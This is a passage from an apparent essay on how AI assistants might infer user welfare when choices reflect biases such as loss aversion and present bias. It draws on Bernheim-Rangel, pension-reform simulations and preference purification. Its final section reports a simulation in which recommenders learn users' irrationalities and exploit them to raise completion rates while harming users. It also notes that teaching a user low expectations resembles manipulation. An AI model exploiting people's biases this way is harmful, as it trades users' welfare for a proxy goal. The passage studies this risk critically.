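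*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposed a rule that avoids taking sides. It distinguishes the options a person chooses between from the frame, meaning any feature of the situation that may affect her choice but shouldn't affect a judgement of her welfare. Examples include the time at which she chooses, a "status quo" label and an arbitrary number she has just seen. Someone first decides which choices to keep in the welfare-relevant domain. Option x then counts as better than option y only if she never chooses y in a retained situation where x is available.

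The hyperbolic discounter plans to wait for a reward of 15 but takes the reward of 10 when month 10 arrives. If the domain includes both choices, neither option counts as better, and the assistant gets no guidance. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a similar reversal. Some people would discard the choice made on the day because they think temptation distorts it, while others would discard the plan because they think people appreciate a reward properly only when it is close. Bernheim and Rangel say that choices alone can't settle which one to discard, so they keep both and accept the ambiguity.

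The rule is just as unhelpful for the student who would sell her mug for $7.12 but pay only $2.87 for one. If ownership counts as a frame, the rule ranks the money above the mug for amounts over $7.12 and below it for amounts under $2.87, but gives no ranking at $5.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that their rule ranks more pairs of options than any other rule that never overrules a retained choice. They also prove that a planner who follows it can't lose money by trading in circles, the way the assistant with the online shopping basket did.

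With present bias, the gap in the rankings can be enormous. Suppose someone has a present-bias factor of 0.95, doesn't otherwise discount, and faces new temptations every day. The rule ranks a later reward above an immediate one only if the later reward is still larger after losing 5% of its remaining value for each day of delay. A reward of 15 tomorrow therefore beats 10 today, but a reward in 30 days has to exceed 10/0.95³⁰, or about 47, and one in a year has to be more than 100 million times as large as the immediate reward. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that the rule may help with short-term procrastination but not with retirement.

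The rule can also treat a bias as a value by accident. If the woman refuses the gamble however it is described, the rule ranks refusing as better, although nobody has shown that her loss aversion is a value. That ranking disappears if she accepts the same gamble when it is described as an even chance of having $10,150 or $9,900 instead of her current $10,000.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a frame. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if somebody else made the decision. A car's colour would, so it is part of the option, but the moment at which the woman chooses would not, so it is part of the frame. Ownership is harder to classify, because she still loses her mug if an assistant sells it for her. Whether the endowment effect is a bias therefore depends on how the options are described. If losing the mug is part of the option, her two prices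 don't conflict, and the assistant should respect both.

### Policies that help either way

Some actions are worth taking whether or not a disputed effect is a mistake. Reck and Seibold simulated two German pension reforms, each of which delays retirement by an average of 4.5 months. Their estimates of the total gain per worker, including the effect on the pension system's finances, were:

| Reform | If the feeling of loss is a bias | If it is a real preference |
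|---|---|---|
| Raise the Normal Retirement Age from 65 to 66 | +€7,638 | +€8,749 |
| Raise the yearly bonus for working past that age from 6% to 10.44% | +€8,219 | −€523 |

Raising the official retirement age helps whether the feeling of loss is a bias or a preference. If it is a bias, workers were retiring too early, and the new age moves them closer to the date they would choose without the bias. If it is a preference, people who work until 66 no longer feel that they are giving up a year of leisure.

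The larger bonus pays people to work past the official retirement age without changing that age. If they really feel the lost leisure as a loss, that loss is equivalent to about €8,700 each, which cancels most of their gain. The best bonus is therefore 20.4% a year if the feeling is a bias, but only 7.8% if it is a preference.

In a supplemental appendix, Reck and Seibold connect this result to Bernheim and Rangel's rule. If both kinds of choice stay in the welfare-relevant domain, the rule ranks options only when the two judgements agree. It can still rank changes in the reference point.

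An assistant working for one person should be careful with these totals, since they include money that goes to the pension system. A higher retirement age usually comes with a benefit cut. When the simulation includes that cut, the average worker loses €2,379 if the feeling is a bias and €1,268 if it is a preference, although the total gain does not change. The results also depend on what people feel they are losing. When Reck and Seibold allowed for a feeling of loss about income as well as leisure, the total gain in the preference case fell from €8,749 to €2,713.

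Taken literally, the simpler version of their model implies that the government should set the official age as high as possible. By the same logic, an assistant could teach the woman to expect very little, so that almost everything felt like a gain. This would count as an improvement whether or not her loss aversion was a mistake, but it looks a lot like manipulation. Reporting only the total of 100 tosses is a milder use of the same idea, especially if she has agreed to it.

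### Is there a true preference to recover?

Reck and Seibold assume that a worker has true preferences and ask whether these include the feeling of loss. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) question that assumption in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They use the term "preference purification" for attempts to reconstruct what people would have preferred if they had reasoned correctly. They argue that this implicitly treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell.

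The objection has little force for the shopper who added up the fees on two phone contracts incorrectly. Once someone corrects the sum, she can decide again. But it is unclear what would remain of the student's valuation of the mug after removing every psychological influence on it. Her price as a chooser, $3.12, also comes from a particular situation, so it may not be the price her inner agent would name. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choices can't reveal a person's true reward function without further assumptions. Infante and colleagues raise the possibility that no such function exists.

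*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends preference purification by distinguishing two kinds of rationality. Procedural rationality is about how well someone reasons, while structural rationality is about whether her attitudes fit together. On this view, an adviser who corrects a choice only has to ask what the person would prefer if her attitudes were coherent, and doesn't need to believe there is a perfect reasoner inside her.

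This is a good answer for the woman who paid $2.30 in fees to end up with the reward she started with, because her choices undo each other, whatever causes them. It helps less with the mug, because coherence doesn't favour any one of the student's options. She could value mugs at $7.12 or at $2.87, whether or not she owns one, or she could keep both prices and say that ownership matters to her.

Sugden proposes giving people more opportunity to get what they want, even if their wants are inconsistent, instead of trying to satisfy their corrected preferences. As Collins explains in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, Sugden wants economics to replace its utilitarian basis with a contractarian one, which looks for arrangements that each individual could agree to. An assistant that followed this approach would find a buyer at $5 and let the student accept or decline, without needing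 to know what the mug was really worth. *The view from manywhere* extends Sugden's criterion so that a situation is better if people are aware of more of the contexts in which they might face a choice. The assistant could show the woman her gamble as a single toss, as one of 100 tosses and as a change in her total savings.

More opportunity isn't always better, though. Bernheim and Rangel imagine someone who picks strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty. Some people deliberately limit their own options by locking away their savings. And an assistant can't always hand the decision back to its user, who may, for example, be asleep when an auction closes.

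### Putting a probability on the dispute

When the assistant has to decide, it can treat the status of loss aversion as uncertain. Let p be the probability that the woman's loss aversion is a value. If it is, accepting the gamble is worth −22.75 to her at a lambda of 1.955, and if it is a mistake, accepting is worth +25. The expected value of accepting is therefore:

25(1 − p) − 22.75p = 25 − 47.75p

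Refusing is worth 0, so the assistant should accept if p is below about 0.52. The same numbers show how much it would be worth to find out the truth before deciding:

| p | Value of accepting now | Value of learning the truth first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +20.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | +1.1 | 11.4 |
| 0.7 | −8.4 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | −18.0 | 2.5 |

At p = 0.5, for example, an assistant that knew the truth would accept and gain 25 half the time and refuse the other half, for an average gain of 12.5. Without that knowledge, its best choice is to accept every time, for an average gain of about 1.1, which is 11.4 less.

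The experiments on separating mistakes from preferences could change p, though no available test reveals the truth. Suppose p starts at 0.5 and a test is right 80% of the time. The assistant would refuse the gamble if the test indicated a value and accept it if the test indicated a mistake, so the test would be worth 6.6. A test that was right only 52% of the time would be worth nothing, because the assistant would accept the gamble whatever the result. If the woman will face 100 such gambles and feel each one separately, learning the truth once is worth about 1,138.

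Naik and Reck (2024) developed a general version of this approach in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. Their planner doesn't know which frame reveals a person's true preferences, so it gives each frame a weight and adds up the weighted welfare. The weights can be either probabilities or philosophical judgements about how much each frame should count. If Infante and colleagues are right that there is no true preference to discover, p in the table above can only be a judgement, and paying for a test to find the true preference makes no sense.

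Naik and Reck describe a cautious rule for designers who cannot settle on a single p. The rule considers every plausible set of weights and picks the action with the best worst case. If p could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, accepting the gamble might be worth as little as −8.4, so the assistant refuses it.

The two approaches can lead to different choices. In the earlier example of 100 workers, a 6% pension default loses $8,000 whether or not changing the rate is a real burden. Making everyone choose loses $25,000 if the burden is real and nothing if it isn't. An assistant following the cautious rule picks the 6% default, while one that maximises expected value makes everyone choose if the probability of a real burden is below 32%.

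The cautious rule is attractive when one bad outcome would be very harmful, but it can be expensive for small, frequent decisions. Following it would mean refusing all 100 gambles and giving up $2,500 on average, even if the designer thought the most likely value of p was 0.3.

### Do the two answers share a scale?

The formula for accepting the gamble adds 25 to −22.75 as if both numbers were in the same units. This assumes that winning a dollar is equally good for the woman whether her loss aversion is a value or a mistake. Under that assumption, losing a dollar is worse for her if her loss aversion is a value.

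It is just as reasonable to assume that losing a dollar is equally bad in both cases, so that a value of loss aversion makes gains count for less. Dividing 22.75 by lambda gives 11.64, and the expected value becomes:

25(1 − p) − 11.64p

The break-even point is now about 0.68 instead of 0.52. If p is 0.6, the assistant refuses on the original scale and accepts on the new one. Her choices can't show which scale is right, because both predict the same behaviour.

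Naik and Reck prove that a planner who satisfies certain conditions, similar to those of standard expected utility theory, must be using some common scale. The proof doesn't identify which one. They consider measuring welfare in money, which works if the person has a starting point where she is equally well off in every frame and extra money adds the same amount to her welfare in each. Loss aversion makes the second condition doubtful, because it changes how a dollar gained compares with a dollar lost. Naik and Reck think the problem is very similar to comparing the welfare of two different people, which also requires a judgement that can't be derived from choices.

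A designer can at least do the calculation with each scale. For this gamble, both lead to the same action unless p is between 0.52 and 0.68.

### Checking the psychology

Sometimes better measurement makes the dispute irrelevant. If the woman's lambda is 1.31, the average from the re-analysis of 17 articles, accepting is worth +9.5 even if loss aversion is a value, so the assistant should accept regardless of p. If her lambda is 2.25, it should accept only if p is below 0.40. A learner that hasn't seen many of her choices has to start from published estimates, so errors in the research can lead directly to bad decisions.

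Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017), in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, responded to low replication rates in several sciences by proposing an organised effort to replicate the research on human values that AI alignment may rely on. Since nobody can repeat every experiment, they wanted researchers to find "linchpin" results, which would greatly increase confidence in a whole body of work if they held up. Researchers would suggest candidates on an open, wiki-style site and debate them until they agreed on priorities.

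One starting point they suggested was the theory of emotion, where researchers disagree about whether emotions are mostly innate or mostly constructed through social inference. That disagreement could matter for loss aversion, because if people learn how much a loss should hurt, an assistant would have less reason to treat the pain as fixed.

Replication could settle whether lambda for ordinary small bets is closer to 1 or to 2, but not whether lambda is part of what someone values. Sarma and colleagues recognised that replication suits only some of the relevant research, and also proposed using workshops, special journal issues and expert discussion to identify the controversies most worth resolving.

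### Asking, waiting and leaving the choice

When an assistant asks a person about her values, the wording of the question can create the answer. Suppose an assistant asks half of its users whether it should protect them from losses, and 70% say yes. It asks the other half whether it should accept bets that make money on average, and 60% say yes. If the two groups are alike, at least 30% of users would say yes to both questions, and so would have given opposite instructions depending on which one they got. An assistant that asked only one of the questions would record the answers as values and miss the conflict.

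The assistant could instead ask each person both questions and let her reconsider if her answers conflict, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did with lottery choices. If she stands by both answers, it shouldn't change p much.

Asking can also change the situation. In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) found that people's social preferences depend on the set of options they face. They conclude that standard choice-based methods mismeasure welfare, even when people choose which set of options to face. They also found that self-reported happiness and satisfaction are not enough to measure it. For example, someone might be content with an assistant that never mentions a charity appeal, but feel obliged to give once it asks. Her donation wouldn't show that she was glad to have been asked.

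If the assistant can't get a clear answer, it can favour actions that are easy to undo. Suppose a bottle of Bordeaux is equally likely to be worth $300 or $100 to its owner, and a buyer offers $200. Selling now would gain or lose him $100 with equal probability, so the average gain is zero. If the assistant can keep the bottle for a month at a cost of $2 and find out what it is worth to him, it can sell if the answer is $100 and keep the bottle otherwise. The average gain from waiting is then 0.5 × $100 − $2 = $48.

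That calculation depends on the assistant learning something during the month. An unsold bottle isn't evidence by itself, so the assistant has to talk to the owner or try selling one bottle and see whether he misses it. Waiting can also do harm. A worker may lose months of employer pension contributions while her assistant waits for her to decide, and an assistant that prefers reversible actions will tend to leave her unenrolled, even if her inertia is the mistake.

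A reversible action may still be permanent in practice, because people tend to leave defaults alone. The assistant could make a pension enrolment expire unless the worker renews it, but then workers who do nothing would lose their enrolment.

Leaving the choice with the person avoids overruling her, and it makes most sense for large, rare decisions such as selling a house. It makes less sense for hundreds of small decisions, which may burden her more than an occasional error would. The assistant also still influences the outcome, since it chooses which options to show, how to describe them and what happens if she doesn't reply.

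For the $150/$100 gamble, the assistant could sensibly compromise by asking her once for a general policy. When p is near 0.5, her answer could be worth much more than a minute of her time, especially if she will face many similar bets. When p is near 0 or 1, the assistant can act without interrupting her, as long as she can easily change the policy.

### The danger of knowing people's biases

An assistant that models someone's biases also learns how to exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, examined this risk with a simulated video recommender. Each day, it picked one of 1,000 videos for a user and tried to make the user watch to the end. Videos differed in five features related to people's preferences, such as genre, and five related to their irrationalities, such as cliff-hangers. The probability of watching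 a whole video was:

e^(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

Δ_R measures how far the video is from the user's preferences, and Δ_p measures how far it is from the tricks that work on that user. The good the video does, compared with doing something else, is 10 − 100Δ_R², so it depends only on how closely the video matches the user's preferences.

Suppose one video has Δ_R² = 0.2 and Δ_p² = 0. The user finishes it 82% of the time but would be 10 points better off doing something else. Another video has Δ_R² = 0.02 and Δ_p² = 0.5. The user finishes it only 59% of the time, but it is worth +8. A recommender that maximizes the completion rate picks the first video, even though it harms the user.

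In Gorman and Armstrong's simulation, averaged over 150 users, a recommender that knew both the users' preferences and their irrationalities got them to finish about 77% of videos, with an average value to the user of about −2.4. A recommender that always chose the video the user would most prefer got them to finish only 46%, but with an average value of about +3. Among recommenders that started with partial knowledge and were rewarded for finished videos, the one that knew only preferences did the least harm at first, but it became more harmful as it learned the users' irrationalities.

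They conclude that it is safer for an AI to learn values directly than to learn biases and deduce values from behaviour. This is a serious objection to methods that infer how someone discounts the future or weighs losses in order to correct for it. However, all the recommenders rewarded for finished videos harmed their users, whatever information they started with, so the wrong goal caused much of the harm. Learning values directly also isn't easy, because people disagree about the normative assumptions it would need for contested biases.

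The simulation also relies on an assumption about which features are tricks. If a viewer enjoys cliff-hangers, a recommender that supplies them does some good. The same uncertainty applies to an insurer that knows the woman would pay up to $11.64 to get out of the $150/$100 gamble and charges her that much to take it over. If losses hurt her as much as her choices suggest, the relief is worth the price. If her loss aversion is a mistake, the deal costs her $36.64, which is the $11.64 she paid plus the $25 she would have won on average.
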